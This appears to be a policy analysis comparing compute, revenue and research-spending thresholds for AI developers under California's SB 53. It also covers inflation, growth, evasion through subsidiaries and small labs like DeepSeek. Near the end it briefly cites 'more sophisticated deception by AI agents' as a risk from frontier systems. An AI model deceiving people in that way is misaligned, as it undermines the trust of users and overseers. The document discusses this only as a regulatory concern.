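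The lower the compute threshold, the more small developers depend on the company test to exempt them. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks returned to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP and warned that the cost to smaller developers could give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

SB 53 is also less entity-based than its revenue test makes it seem. The test helps select companies, but even a large developer's safety framework and reports on risks from internal use only have to cover models above 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would close this gap, because a company's spending would bring it under the law and its duties could extend to all its models.

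### Revenue or research spending?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers thresholds based on a company's revenue. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that small and large companies both try to build successful models, so a test based on training cost or compute will not reliably separate them. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* adds that training costs are almost impossible to add up when developers start from open models and combine parts built elsewhere. Revenue, by contrast, shows when a product has reached the market and how widely people use it.

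The firm invests in start-ups that a revenue test would exempt, but it is right that revenue is simple to measure, because companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes. However, a model can cause harm before anyone pays for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer using an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Thieves could also steal an unreleased model. Revenue is a reasonable measure if lawmakers mainly want to regulate products, but SB 53 also covers internal use and theft.

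A threshold based on research spending would apply earlier than one based on revenue, and it would cover a laboratory that has investors but no customers. But research spending is harder to measure. A company like Google would have to separate its spending on general-purpose AI from the rest of its research, and decide how to divide the cost of chips that both train models and run them for customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that legislators will find changes in companies easier to follow than changes in models. That is plausible, since they estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

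Companies might also try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with such tricks before, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. Evasion would also be easy to notice among so few companies. California and New York already add the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). But an investor that pays for most of a laboratory's work without controlling the laboratory would not count as an affiliate.

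### How company tests age

SB 53 sets its revenue threshold at $500 million and does not adjust it for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, in ten years $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money.

Industry growth matters much more than inflation. A company with $50 million in revenue that triples its sales every year passes $500 million in about 25 months. Spending has grown even faster. A $1 billion spending test might not have covered Anthropic in 2023, depending on its research costs other than compute, but by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending $1 billion on compute and infrastructure about every nine days. If other developers' budgets grow similarly, a fixed spending test will cover many companies far behind the leaders, just as a fixed compute threshold covers many ordinary models.

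Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company test to need updating much less often than a model test, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The list of leading companies may well be stable, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's example identifies them by budget, and budgets change, so a legislature would still have to update the amount. Until it did, mistakes would probably do less damage than under a model test, because a company that has just reached $1 billion in research spending can afford to write a safety report, even if it isn't at the frontier.

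Revenue tests also lag behind a company's growth. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. It could have released several models by then. Counting planned spending for the current year, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, avoids this delay but relies on the company's own forecast.

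### Small companies with dangerous models

The most serious objection is that small companies will be able to build models that once only very large companies could. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chip prices keep falling on trend, a capability that cost $70 million in chip rental in late 2023 would cost about $780,000 in late 2026. Those figures exclude staff and failed experiments, but a company could spend many times $780,000 and remain far below any of the revenue or spending tests.

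Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing SB 1047. The report cautioned against general tests of company size, such as headcount, and said training compute might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). It said that size tests could miss a small company with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and could cover big companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. A test of AI research spending would largely avoid covering those big companies, but it could still miss small ones like DeepSeek.

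Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, used the passage to argue against SB 53. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they said the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". But their example, DeepSeek-V3, does not support keeping the compute test either, because the model was so far below California's compute threshold that the law would not have covered it even without a revenue test. Covering such a model requires a much lower compute threshold or a test of capability.

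Unlike company tests, compute thresholds can spare a large company's minor models. Under a rule triggered only by spending, Google might have to assess a small model that summarises emails on a phone, unless the law exempted it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Newsom's veto, calls compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. In its comments on the California report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also preferred them to company tests "at present", if lawmakers combined them with other measures and updated them often. Both assessments came before Anthropic's disclosure, which weakens the case for using 10^26 FLOP to decide which companies to regulate, but matters less for a much lower threshold that only exempts trivial models.

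Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company rules may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread, but argue that they would still be necessary, because the companies with the most advanced systems will create risks that others do not, such as more sophisticated deception by AI agents. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. A second set of company rules might work if only a few smaller companies were building dangerous systems, but they doubt the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

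This reply is a convincing defence of regulating large developers, but it leaves the start-up in the table without any duties. SB 53 has the same gap, which its findings leave to later legislation. The July 2025 version of the bill required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal promptly if the office determined that smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The office could not extend the law to them itself. Lawmakers removed that duty before the bill passed. The Department of Technology could still warn the legislature about a dangerous start-up in its yearly review of the definitions, but its instructions don't require it to look for one.
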